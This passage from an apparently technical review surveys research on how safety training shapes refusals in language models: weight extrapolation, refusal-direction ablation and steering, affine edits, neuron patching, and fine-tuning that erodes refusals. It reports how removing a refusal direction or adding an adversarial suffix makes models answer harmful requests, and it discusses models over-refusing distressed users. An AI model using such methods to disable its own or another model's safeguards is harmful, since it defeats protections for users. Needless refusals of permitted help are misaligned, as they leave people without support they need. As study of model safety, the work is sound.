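| Data for later fine-tuning | ASR without extrapolation (%) | ASR with extrapolation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems (GSM8K) | 11 | 0 |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 32 | 9 |
| General instructions (Dolly) | 52 | 7 |
| 100 harmful examples | 63 | 9 |
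| 10 examples of an obedient persona | 84.3 | 42.3 |

The last result is uncertain because it averages three very different runs (12%, 38% and 77%). On a version of the model aligned with only 22,500 examples, extrapolation raised the same attack's success rate from 69.3% to 81.3%.

The extrapolated model could still learn new tasks. After training on maths problems, its accuracy was 36.5%, compared with 37.1% without extrapolation. But before any later fine-tuning, its helpfulness had fallen from 2.08 to 1.79 on a five-point scale, and it answered some harmful requests with just "No". Extrapolating every direction by the same amount cut helpfulness to 1.53 and produced broken sentences.

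Perin and colleagues attribute the gain to the model's position in weight space. Their aligned model sat in a narrow valley of low attack success, and extrapolation moved it to a flatter region where the same fine-tuning no longer made it unsafe. If this is right, extrapolation can protect refusals by moving the model away from the edge of its safety basin, regardless of how it affects the clusters.

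### Weight changes aimed at one behaviour

*Editing models with task arithmetic* introduced the term "task vector" for a model's weights after fine-tuning on a task minus its weights before fine-tuning. Its experiments showed that adding, subtracting and combining task vectors changes a model's behaviour. ΔW is a task vector for safety, but like any task vector, it also contains whatever else the model learned during fine-tuning.

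*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* fine-tunes a model twice, once to produce a behaviour and once to produce its opposite, and subtracts one weight change from the other to try to isolate that behaviour. Effects common to both, such as a shared answer format, should largely cancel. For traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, the method's effects often generalised further than those of activation steering.

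For refusal, the subtraction appears to be less precise. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) compared this whole-model edit with one restricted to a circuit, a small part of the model that its method identifies as important for refusal. It set the strength of the whole-model edit so that both edited models refused harmful requests at similar rates. Across five categories of harm, the model with the whole-model edit almost always refused more harmless requests. The direction found by subtraction therefore seems to include a general tendency to refuse.

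Changing a model's weights to make it safer can reduce its general ability, which limits how much of the change developers can use. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) blended base models with versions trained to withstand attacks, a method called adversarial training. It considered using up to half of the weight change. The largest share that kept accuracy on a common-sense test within 0.05 of the base model's was 20% for two Llama models and 30% for a Qwen model.

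### Whether safety has its own weight subspace

*LoX* shows that six directions per matrix are enough to keep attack success low, but those directions could also serve other abilities. The result therefore does not establish that safety occupies its own subspace, meaning a set of directions in weight space that other abilities do not use. If safety had such a subspace, developers could strengthen or protect it without harming other abilities.

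Ponkshe and colleagues found that the strongest directions of a safety update also serve other abilities. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on a mixture of maths problems and harmful answers, then kept only part of the update. Keeping the part along the strongest half of the directions raised maths accuracy from 47% to 55% and harmfulness from 1.55 to 1.80 on a five-point scale. Keeping an equal number of random directions gave a maths accuracy of 52% and a harmfulness score of 1.68.

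They also looked for a safety subspace outside the strongest directions of the safety update. If one existed, safety training and harmful training should both change it, in opposite ways, so their updates should overlap more with each other than with an update from maths training. In models tuned specifically for safety, the largest overlap was instead between the safety and maths updates. The pattern held across several Llama and Qwen models, and the results were similar when they used DPO for the safety tuning.

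This is good evidence against a subspace that developers could find from the directions ΔW writes to. It is weaker evidence about the input side, where ΔW distinguished unsafe from safe requests in the small model.

Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, recorded the activations entering each weight matrix for harmful prompts paired with refusals, and found the directions along which those activations varied most. They then rewrote each matrix W in coordinates based on these directions, as WU, where U contains the directions. This changes how the weights are described but not how the model behaves. Finally, they froze the 10% of coefficients that most affected the loss on refusals and fine-tuned the rest on an ordinary task.

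The test model was a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B. Each score below is the average of its results on plain harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak. Lower scores are safer.

| Coefficients frozen during fine-tuning | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 53.84 |
| 10%, original coordinates | 33.95 |
| 30%, original coordinates | 21.44 |
| 50%, original coordinates | 18.43 |
| 10%, new coordinates | 14.67 |

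Freezing a tenth of the coefficients in the new coordinates preserved more safety than freezing half of the coefficients in the original coordinates. At least in this model, safety-relevant information is therefore more concentrated than it appears in the original weights. Kim and colleagues' result is compatible with the overlap Ponkshe and colleagues found, because freezing a coefficient preserves everything it contributes to, including abilities unrelated to safety.

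## Moving activations along the line between the clusters

Scaling the weight change from safety training shifts activations along every direction that the training affected. Steering and ablation can test a single direction without changing the weights, and the obvious choice is the line between the mean activations for harmful and harmless inputs. If the separation along that line causes refusal, moving a harmless input's activations toward the harmful mean should make the model refuse, and removing the component along the line from a harmful input's activations should make it answer.

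### Finding and choosing a direction

Arditi and colleagues computed the difference-in-means direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded activations at the tokens the chat format inserts between the user's instruction and the model's reply. By that point, attention has brought in information from the whole request. For each layer and each of these positions, they subtracted the mean harmless activation from the mean harmful activation to get a vector r. The length of r is the distance between the two means, so adding r moves an average harmless input onto the harmful mean.

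This gives one candidate for every combination of layer and position, or 160 for a model with 32 layers and five positions. To choose among them, Arditi and colleagues used 32 more instructions of each kind and a quick estimate of refusal. If p is the total probability of the tokens that usually open the model's refusals, the estimate is log(p / (1 − p)), which is zero when a refusal is as likely as not.

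The chosen direction was the candidate whose ablation lowered this number most on harmful instructions, among those that met three conditions. Adding the direction had to raise the average above zero on harmless instructions. Ablating it had to leave the model's next-token probabilities on harmless instructions nearly unchanged. It also had to come from the first four-fifths of the layers, because a direction near the end might only represent the word "I", and removing it would then block the wording of an apology without affecting any earlier decision.

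The final tests used instructions that appeared in neither of these sets, so the results do not depend on memorised prompts. But the search favours whichever candidate changes refusals most. Arditi and colleagues therefore describe their work as showing that such a direction exists, not how best to find it. Some candidates also passed more easily than others. The average after addition was 7.7 for Llama-3 8B and 0.13 for Llama-3 70B, which is barely above the threshold.

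Researchers have to repeat the search for each model, even when models share a training recipe. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) examined twelve models, made by post-training each of three base models four times. It considered candidates from 16 layers and seven positions, and no candidate passed the selection filters in all twelve models.

Difference-in-means is still a standard method. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) analyses it first because it is simple, widely used and effective at steering refusal.

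### Thirteen chat models

Arditi and colleagues tested whether r was sufficient to cause refusal by adding it only at the layer it came from. To test whether r was necessary for refusal, they removed the component along r at every layer, so that later layers could not restore it. They applied both operations at all token positions.

The 13 models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families and had between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, they refused nearly all harmful requests and usually answered harmless ones. The two operations reduced refusals of harmful requests and increased refusals of harmless ones.

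For Llama-3 8B, Arditi and colleagues also compared ablation with subtracting r at one layer. The last column gives the model's loss on replies the unmodified model wrote to harmless instructions. A higher loss means the intervention disturbed ordinary behaviour more.

| Intervention | Harmful requests refused (%) | Replies judged safe (%) | Loss on harmless replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 97 | 0.195 |
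| Ablation | 1 | 15 | 0.213 |
| Subtraction | 1 | 16 | 0.441 |

Under ablation, the model refused 1% of requests, but 15% of its replies were still safe. Some replies contain neither a refusal phrase nor harmful content, for example when a model corrects a false premise or gives a useless answer.

Ablation seems to act on something earlier than the model's choice of words. In a single example, Arditi and colleagues asked the ablated Llama-3 8B to repeat a typical refusal sentence, and it did. This suggests that ablation does not work just by stopping the model from producing the words of a refusal.

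The claim of necessity is weaker when the prompt contains instructions to be cautious. Llama-2's default system prompt, which is text placed before the user's request, includes an instruction not to give harmful answers. Arditi and colleagues applied an intervention equivalent to ablation and measured attack success on 159 harmful requests.

| Model | ASR without system prompt (%) | ASR with system prompt (%) |
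|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 79.9 | 22.6 |
| Llama-2 13B | 61.0 | 6.9 |
| Llama-2 70B | 62.9 | 4.4 |

The ablated Llama-2 models could therefore still avoid harmful answers, probably by following the safety guidance in their system prompt as they would any other instruction. Qwen's default system prompt contains no safety guidance, and including it made much less difference.

Ablation lowered scores on standard tests of general ability by less than one percentage point, averaged over the models. Some losses were larger, such as Qwen 7B's drop from 48.1% to 41.8% on maths problems. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell in all 13 models, by between 1.0 and 5.9 points. That test includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, which a cautious model may answer differently for reasons unrelated to knowledge. The small losses on the other tests make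 it unlikely that ablation stopped refusals by breaking the models.

### Where the direction comes from, and how a suffix suppresses it

Safety training may not create the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues took the direction from four chat models and compared it with activations in the corresponding base models, which had received no safety training. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The base models' activations also had high similarity with the direction on harmful instructions and low similarity on harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues infer that safety training links refusal to an existing distinction between harmful and harmless instructions.

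Jain and colleagues, by contrast, found no separation between safe and unsafe prompts in the pretrained Llama-2 7B. The two results are compatible because Jain and colleagues measured distances across whole MLP activations, where a difference along one direction can be obscured by thousands of others. The models and prompts also differed. If the base model already distinguishes safe from unsafe prompts, safety training may change refusals partly by changing how later layers use that distinction, as well as by moving the clusters apart.

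Arditi and colleagues also used the refusal direction to study an adversarial suffix, a string of apparently meaningless text that an algorithm has optimised to prevent refusals. They added one to 128 harmful instructions and gave them to Qwen 1.8B. The similarity between the last token's activation and the refusal direction fell to about the level seen with harmless instructions. With a random suffix of the same length, the similarity stayed high.

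The drop appears to start in attention. Each attention layer has several heads, which independently bring in information from earlier tokens. The eight heads that normally contribute most to the refusal direction contributed far less when the suffix was present. They also attended mostly to the suffix and much less to the harmful instruction.

This fits the account in which a successful jailbreak lands in the safe cluster, and it suggests how a jailbreak could get there. However, the evidence covers only one suffix and one small model. It is also observational, since Arditi and colleagues did not restore the missing component to see whether the model would refuse again.

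### An example in one dimension

Subtraction and ablation reduced refusals equally in Llama-3 8B but disturbed harmless replies by different amounts. The component along r is enough to explain the difference. Suppose it is 2 for the average harmless input and 6 for the average harmful one, so r has length 4. The last column shows a harmful input with a component of 7, above the harmful average.

| Edit | Harmless, at 2 | Harmful, at 6 | Harmful, at 7 |
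|---|---|---|---|
| Add 4 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Subtract 4 | −2 | 2 | 3 |
| Project out (ablation) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Project out, then add 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Affine edit, α = 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Affine edit, α = 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Subtracting 4 moves the average harmful input to the harmless mean, but it also moves the average harmless input to −2, a value that rarely occurred in training. Ablation moves the harmless input only from 2 to 0. Arditi and colleagues saw the same pattern in Gemma 7B, where subtraction pushed harmless activations far outside their usual range and ablation moved them much less.

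Projection has a different problem because it puts every input at 0, which lies outside both clusters. If the model answers a harmful input at 0, it may be treating the input as safe, or the input may just have left the region where the model refuses. Zero would be neutral only if the harmless mean were there.

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, propose a correction. A linear function of an activation has to be zero when the activation is zero, but an affine function can also have a constant term. Their affine edit removes the input's component along r, puts back the component of the harmless mean, and then adds a chosen multiple of r:

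h′ = h − proj(h) + proj(harmless mean) + αr

Here proj(·) is the part of a vector that lies along r. For the input at 7, the formula gives 7 − 7 + 2 + 4α, which is 2 when α = 0 and 6 when α = 1. The result no longer depends on where the input started. Subtracting the projection and adding r without the correction of 2 would put every input at 4, midway between the clusters.

Marshall and colleagues tested the edit on ten models, applying it at a single hand-picked layer near the middle of each. One model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, is a recurrent network, which reads text in sequence and carries its memory forward in a fixed-size state. Ablation made this model produce nonsense, while the affine edit with α = 0 produced coherent replies without refusals. The location of the harmless mean can therefore determine whether the results of an ablation experiment are interpretable.

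The affine edit is a better test of the cluster hypothesis because it moves a harmful input to a place along r that harmless inputs occupy. If only the component along r mattered, the model would refuse harmful and harmless prompts at the same rate for any given α. In Llama 3 8B, the two rates came close together only when Marshall and colleagues went past the means, to α = −0.5 and α = 1.5. So either the rest of the activation still carries some information about refusal, or the estimated direction is slightly wrong. A more thorough method of erasing information did not help and often made the results worse.

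### Choosing a direction by internal similarity

The selection methods above depend on the model's output. Arditi and colleagues looked for the usual first words of a refusal, and Marshall and colleagues inspected judged replies. In *COSMIC*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) choose a direction from activations alone. If the direction that best turns one cluster into the other also changes refusals, this is better evidence that the position of an input matters than if the direction had been chosen for its effect on refusals.

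COSMIC first finds the tenth of the layers where harmful and harmless prompts have the least similar activations. For each candidate direction, it then averages the activations in those layers over four kinds of run and computes

score = cos(harmless with r added, harmful) + cos(harmful with r removed, harmless)

where cos is cosine similarity. The first term is high if addition makes harmless prompts look like harmful ones inside the model. The second is high if ablation does the reverse. The candidate with the highest total wins, after a check that it does not disturb harmless prompts too much.

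On eight models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, this method usually did about as well as selection by refusal phrases. However, as Siu and colleagues suggest, the compared layers probably come after those that determine whether the model refuses, so similar activations there may partly reflect similar upcoming replies.

They also tested COSMIC in a case where output-based selection cannot work. An extra instruction made each model refuse every validation prompt, harmful or not, so refusal phrases could not distinguish good candidate directions from bad ones. They then tested the chosen directions without that instruction on 512 harmful and 512 harmless prompts.

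| Model | Harmful prompts, ASR: ablation (%) | Harmful prompts, ASR: affine edit (%) | Harmless prompts refused: addition (%) | Harmless prompts refused: affine edit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63 | 84 | 100 | 98 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 83 | 78 | 46 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90 | 81 | 76 | 95 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 89 | 57 | 63 | 63 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 46 | 78 | 100 | 98 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0 | 53 | 3 | 76 |

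Most of these results were within a few points of those from ordinary validation prompts. The main exception was addition in Llama-3.1-70B, which caused refusals 46% of the time, compared with 70% on the validation prompts. Neither type of edit was best in every case. Ablation had no effect on Gemma-2-27B, whose activations for harmful and harmless prompts were unusually similar, but the affine edit worked about half the time. In the two largest models, removing refusals was easier than causing them, so a direction can be nearly necessary for refusal without being fully sufficient.

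In a harder version, the models refused all the prompts used to compute the means, so any difference between the means had to come from the requests and not the replies. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating the resulting direction gave an attack success rate of 84%, higher than before, which suggests that the model's refusals depend on a distinction between requests and not just on the coming reply. In Qwen2.5-72B, the rate fell from 89% to 17%, so that conclusion does not hold for it.

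### How the effect changes with dose

Researchers can add different multiples of r. If position along the line controls refusal, a larger push toward the unsafe cluster should produce more refusals until the model refuses everything. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports that Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived a curve relating the size of the push to the response in a simplified model. The curve is S-shaped, flat at both ends and steep in the middle, and the context shifts it left or right. The same multiple of r can therefore change the reply to one prompt and have no effect on the reply to another.

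Measurements on real models partly match this. *Genesis Steering* (2026) added refusal vectors to Tülu-3-8B at four increasing strengths and counted refusals of safe XSTest prompts. Five vectors produced nearly the same curve of refusals against strength.

| Dose | Refusals, five refusal vectors (%) | Refusals, random direction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 52–55 | 16 |
| Second | 95–98 | 20 |
| Third | 99–100 | 24 |
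| Highest | 99–100 | 23 |

The refusal rate levels off at the third dose, but the quality of the text keeps falling. By one of the two reported measures, none of the output was degenerate at the first two doses, 23–43% was at the third, and 73–94% was at the highest. Results from the highest dose are therefore weak evidence about how refusal normally works.

Removal works similarly. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) tested five ablation strengths on Qwen3-8B. Most refusals remained at the lowest strength, none remained at the middle one, and the highest made the text less coherent.

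*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that stronger steering increased refusals of both harmful and benign prompts. Directions taken from different categories of refusal gave distinct curves at moderate strengths but almost identical ones at high strengths, so testing only at one high strength can hide differences between directions.

Stronger steering toward refusal does not always make a model refuse more. Siu and colleagues steered five weakly aligned models toward refusal. Other developers had trained some of these models to comply with everything. At α = 1, attack success fell by 10–20%, with little increase in refusals of harmless prompts. At α = 2 and α = 3, the results became erratic, and a weakened Gemma-2-9B gave more harmful answers than it had without steering. Either refusal in these models does not depend on position along a straight line, or the difference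 between the means was a poor estimate of that line's direction.

### Refusals to people who disclose suicidal thoughts

A direction computed from harmful requests can also affect a model's replies to messages that don't ask for harmful help. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) studied replies to social-media posts in which people disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Refusing to respond to such a post can leave someone in distress without support. They computed the direction from 255 harmful and 255 harmless instructions, excluding any that mentioned suicide or self-harm.

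The control for each intervention was a random direction of matched length. On ordinary harmful requests, ablating the refusal direction reduced refusals from 95% to 12% in Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and from 87% to 2% in Llama-3.1-8B. With the random direction, the refusal rates were 94% and 89%.

The effect carried over to the disclosures. The test sets contained a high share of posts that the models had originally refused to engage with. These are the results for posts from Reddit:

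| Measure | Phi-4-mini: before | Phi-4-mini: ablation | Phi-4-mini: random | Llama-3.1-8B: before | Llama-3.1-8B: ablation | Llama-3.1-8B: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit refusal (%) | 19.7 | 0.5 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 0.0 | 15.2 |
| Any refusal to engage (%) | 35.3 | 18.6 | 31.4 | 34.0 | 0.3 | 30.9 |
| Reply names the risk of suicide or self-harm (%) | 49.8 | 38.4 | 51.9 | 73.7 | 52.6 | 74.5 |
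| Reply flagged for at least one risk (%) | 44.7 | 71.4 | 47.8 | 48.2 | 71.9 | 46.4 |

Ablating the direction made the models engage more often, but the replies were worse. A judge model flagged more of them for problems such as overlooking signs of distress or giving inaccurate information. The models also named the risk of suicide less often, so removing the direction seems to have affected how they responded to the danger as well as whether they declined.

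A written protocol from clinicians worked much better. When Goel and colleagues included it in the prompt along with labels describing the post, refusals fell to 1.7% in Phi-4-mini and flagged replies to 2.9%. The protocol also lowered the activations' component along the refusal direction, so the team tested whether this decrease accounted for the protocol's effect. They measured the average decrease, then subtracted it from the activations in runs without the protocol and added it back in runs with the protocol.

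In Phi-4-mini, subtraction alone cut refusals from 35.3% to 15.2%, about 60% of the protocol's full effect. Adding the component back raised refusals under the protocol from 1.7% to 10.5%, about a quarter of the way to the original rate. The shift along the direction seems to account for part of the drop in refusals. Flagged replies stayed at 3.7% when the component was added back, so the improvement in quality came mostly from something other than this shift.

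The result was less clear at a different layer of Phi-4-mini, where a random shift also reduced refusals considerably, to 24.0%, compared with 18.7% for the refusal direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, random shifts reduced refusals about as much as the shift along the refusal direction, and adding the component back did not restore refusals.

The two models also needed very different steering strengths. Using 200 Reddit posts, Goel and colleagues added the refusal direction while the models followed the clinicians' protocol. They counted a reply as degenerate if it was highly repetitive or contained too few ordinary words.

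| Dose (multiple of r) | Phi-4-mini: refusals (%) | Phi-4-mini: degenerate (%) | Llama-3.1-8B: refusals (%) | Llama-3.1-8B: degenerate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.5 | 44.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 0.75 | 94.5 | 62.5 | 23.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.75, random direction | 1.5 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A study that tested only a dose of 0.5 would have found a strong effect in one model and none in the other. On ordinary harmless instructions, the same dose made Phi-4-mini refuse 72% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 10% of the time. But 45% of Phi-4-mini's replies were degenerate, so the 72% figure overstates how cleanly the direction controls refusal.

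### Small models and large pushes

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, measured doses relative to the length of the activation, which makes them easier to compare between models. The refusals in that study are admissions that the model does not know an answer, and may not use the same mechanism as safety refusals. The direction also came from a linear classifier, not from a difference in means.

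Kazei pushed the last prompt token once toward refusal, on 30 questions that Qwen3-1.7B had answered wrongly.

| Push, relative to activation length | Replies that open like a refusal (%) | Replies judged to be refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 50 | 13 |
| 0.9 | 97 | 30 |
| 1.8 | 100 | 30 |

The largest push made every reply open like a refusal, but most replies then answered the question. Forcing the model to start with the word "As", with no change to its activations, produced refusals 37% of the time. The push therefore seems to work mainly by determining the first word. This is a reason for caution about measures based only on the start of a reply, including the estimate Arditi and colleagues used to select directions.

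Kazei found a larger effect in Gemma 2 2B. A push of 0.31 turned 30% of wrong answers into refusals and a push of 0.92 turned 40%, compared with 3–20% for random directions. Pushes several times the activation's length turned up to 87% into refusals. Llama 3.2 3B already refused almost every question it could not answer, which left only 12 wrong answers to test.

A very large push can remove refusals even when its direction is random. In Kazei's experiment on pushing Qwen3-1.7B away from refusal, one of three random directions turned 16 of 30 refusals into wrong answers when the push was 1.2 times the activation's length. At 0.3 times the length, random directions left at least 29 of the 30 refusals in place, while the real directions left between 6 and 12.

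Small models may be particularly easy to disturb. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) ablated random directions in three Qwen3 models. Removing even ten directions did not change refusal rates in the 8B and 14B models, but in the 1.7B model, attack success rose from 22% to 45%.

The ranking of model families also varies between studies. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that adding refusal directions affected Llama models most, Qwen moderately and Gemma least. But Gemma responded most in Kazei's tests, and Llama responded weakly in Goel and colleagues' tests. The studies used different layers, directions and scales for the dose, so a weak response at one dose does not show that a model's refusals are independent of the direction.

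### Models that reason before they answer

Arditi and colleagues studied models that reply immediately. Many newer models first write a chain of thought, which is reasoning that becomes part of their input when they write the answer. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) tested steering on 100 harmful instructions that such models refused. Steering was more effective when the model could write new reasoning while being steered than when its original reasoning stayed in place.

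The study also took compliant reasoning from a steered run and gave it to the model with steering off, to measure the effect of the text alone. It concludes that the written reasoning and the residual stream together determine refusal. Even for models that reply immediately, success with one direction does not show that only that direction controls refusal. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) found that even five directions together did not fully capture refusal in general contexts.

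## Copying activations between models with and without working safety training

Steering and ablation show what a direction does inside one model, but not whether safety training works by changing that direction. To test this, researchers run two versions of a model on the same prompt, one with working safety training and one without, and copy activations from one into the other without changing either version's weights. If the version without working safety training starts refusing harmful requests, the copied activations contain enough of what training changed to cause refusals.

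Patching between a harmful and a harmless prompt inside one model, as Nguyen and colleagues did, also transfers differences in topic and wording. When the prompt x is the same and only the model differs, the patch transfers

h_trained(x) − h_untrained(x)

which comes entirely from the weight change. This design is the closest researchers have come to testing mediation.

Both models must read the same text, including any part of the answer already written, or their activations will differ because the text differs. The copied activations must also have the same meaning in both models, which is more likely when one model is a lightly fine-tuned version of the other.

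### Safety neurons

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) used this design in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* to look for the parts of a model that safety training acts on. They studied neurons, the individual numbers computed between an MLP's two matrices. Llama-2 7B has 352,256 of them.

They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B on ordinary conversations, then used DPO to train each one to prefer harmless answers. For both stages they used (IA)³, a light method that leaves the original weights alone and learns a multiplier for each neuron. Each neuron therefore keeps its role, and only its strength changes. The procedure had five steps:

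1. Collect the instruction-tuned model's answers to 200 prompts.
2. Run both the instruction-tuned and the safety-tuned model over those prompts and answers, recording every neuron at every token of the answers.
3. Give each neuron a change score, the root mean square of the difference between its two activations.
4. Rank the neurons by this score and select those at the top.
5. Generate new answers with the instruction-tuned model. At every token, run the safety-tuned model on the text so far and copy in its values for the selected neurons.

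For example, a neuron whose activation differs by 0.3 at one token and 0.1 at another has a change score of √((0.09 + 0.01)/2) ≈ 0.22. The fifth step has to cover every token because an answer can start safely and then become harmful.

Chen and colleagues measured safety with a cost model, which is trained separately and gives safer answers lower scores. They report that copying the activations of about 20,000 neurons into the instruction-tuned models recovered over 90% of the safety-tuned models' safety performance. Those neurons make up 5.7% of the total in Llama-2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma. The last column below, calculated from their scores, gives the share of the improvement from safety training that copying reproduced.

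| Model and test | Instruction-tuned | With copied neurons | Safety-tuned | Share of gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, BeaverTails | −2.4 | −12.0 | −11.8 | 102 |
| Mistral, BeaverTails | −7.6 | −13.3 | −13.5 | 97 |
| Gemma, BeaverTails | −8.2 | −12.6 | −13.6 | 81 |
| Llama-2, HarmBench | 5.0 | −8.0 | −11.0 | 81 |
| Mistral, HarmBench | 3.7 | −4.3 | −6.1 | 82 |
| Gemma, HarmBench | 1.0 | −8.1 | −11.9 | 71 |

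The 90% figure seems to come from comparing the final scores directly (for Gemma on BeaverTails, 12.6/13.6 is 93%), so it overstates the share of the gain in some cases. The effect is still large. Copying the activations improved safety on all four collections of harmful prompts that Chen and colleagues tried, even though they had selected the neurons using prompts from a different dataset. It barely affected how well the instruction-tuned models predicted ordinary text, raising their perplexity on Wikipedia articles (lower is better) by at most 0.1.

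As a control, Chen and colleagues copied 20,000 random neurons, with the same number from each layer, and found no effect. This shows that a large patch does not by itself make the model safer. But the control is easy to pass, because training changed only a small fraction of neurons by much, and copying a neuron that has the same value in both models does nothing. A harder control would copy neurons that some other kind of training had changed by the same amount.

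In a related experiment, they trained models to be helpful instead of harmless and found that the neurons that changed most were largely the same as in harmlessness training, with about 15,000 on both lists. Copying the helpful model's activations for these neurons into the harmless model made it more helpful and less safe, and copying in the other direction did the opposite. "Safety neurons" therefore also affect helpfulness, which fits the overlap that Ponkshe and colleagues found in weight space.

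(IA)³ training only rescales neurons, so copying all of them should reproduce the safety-tuned model exactly. The finding is that copying only 20,000 is enough. The copied values come from a full run of the safety-tuned model, so a neuron in a late layer reflects changes that training made to thousands of earlier neurons, including ones that were not copied.

The outcome is also a learned safety score, not a refusal rate. The score correlates fairly well with GPT-4's ratings of harmlessness (−0.77, negative because the two scales run in opposite directions), but an answer that gives milder advice can score as safer without being a refusal. Chen and colleagues say they identified which neurons affect safety but not how, and that full fine-tuning might involve different neurons.

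### Refusals lost to harmless training

Researchers can also start with a model that refuses, damage its refusals through further training, and copy activations from the original to see which ones restore the refusals. The training data doesn't need to contain anything harmful. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 100 ordinary instructions. Some versions had received extra safety training and began with an attack success rate of 0%. Fine-tuning raised their rates to 60–86% for Llama and 64–72% for Qwen.

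Guo and colleagues explain this as a change in output routing. They argue that a model learns to represent harmful content in pre-training, and that safety training teaches it to route those representations to a refusal instead of an answer. They argue that later fine-tuning on harmless data disrupts this routing but leaves the representations mostly intact.

Their first evidence comes from the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate activation to see which tokens already score highest. At each layer, they computed the refusal margin, the gap between the top refusal logit and the top compliance logit.

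In the safety-trained Llama model, the refusal logit rose through the late layers and overtook the compliance logit near the output. After harmless fine-tuning, the refusal logit still rose, but the compliance logit rose earlier and surpassed it.

Guo and colleagues then copied the safety-trained model's activation into the fine-tuned model, one layer at a time, at the position where the model chooses the first word of its answer. The effect was larger at later layers. At the final layer, the patch restored 96.9% of the original refusal margin, and copying the fine-tuned model's activation into the safety-trained model made that model's margin negative. They conclude that computation in the final layer is the main cause of the lost refusals.

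### Why a patch at the last layer nearly always works

The 96.9% figure does not support that conclusion. After the last layer, a transformer only normalises the activation and multiplies it by an output matrix W_U:

logits = W_U · norm(h_last)

If h_last comes from the safety-trained model, the logits will be almost the same as that model's, wherever the damage occurred. Only changes to the normalisation and the output matrix can account for the missing 3.1%, so fine-tuning changed those two parts very little, and the damage could still be in any layer.

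Suppose a network has four layers, each of which adds 1 to the refusal margin, for a total of 4. Fine-tuning lowers the total to 0 in one of three ways. Copying the original model's state at some layer into the fine-tuned model restores the contributions up to that layer but does not repair the later ones.

| Contributions after fine-tuning | Restored at layer 1 (%) | Layer 2 (%) | Layer 3 (%) | Layer 4 (%) |
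|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage in layer 1: −3, 1, 1, 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Damage spread evenly: 0, 0, 0, 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
| Damage in layer 4: 1, 1, 1, −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The last column is always 100%, so the useful result is the depth at which the effect first rises. An early rise means the later layers can still turn a good state into a refusal, while a rise only at the end means the late layers override whatever state they receive.

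In Guo and colleagues' experiment, the effect of patching rose in the late layers, which favours their account. But they patched only one token position, so later attention layers could still bring in information from the other tokens, whose activations came from the damaged model. This would weaken patches in early and middle layers even if the late layers worked normally.

Their other evidence for the final layer is a measure of how sharply the probability of a refusal responds to changes in the weights. For the final layer's MLP, this sharpness increased 11.2 times after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 1.2 times for answers to science questions. However, they calculated it from gradients of the log-probability of refusals, which tend to be larger when refusals are less likely. The increase may therefore be partly because the model refuses less often.

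### The depth at which refusals return

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, ran a more complete version of the test. They copied the original model's full state at one layer, for every token of the prompt and answer, and counted refusals in the finished replies. They treated the result at the last layer as the ceiling and compared the other layers with it. Their six models had lost their refusals through training on 100 harmful examples, so the damage may differ from the damage caused by harmless training.

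Copying the original model's state into the damaged model restored refusals abruptly once the copied layer was deep enough. In one set of runs on Llama-3.1-8B, the damaged model refused at most 5% of the time when the state was copied at layer 12, 77–91% at layer 15, and 90–93% at layer 18, which is close to the original model's rate. Across the six models, this jump came between 47% and 81% of the way through the network. From that depth on, the damaged model's remaining layers could still produce refusals when given a state from the original model.

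A full state contains everything the model has computed so far, so copying it might restore refusals for reasons unrelated to the request. Lee and colleagues checked this by copying in the original model's state for a harmless prompt, and refusals stayed close to zero. This control is essential because full-state patches don't always pass it. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found that these patches restored refusals in two small models under a jailbreak, but the average state from harmless prompts restored them just as completely.

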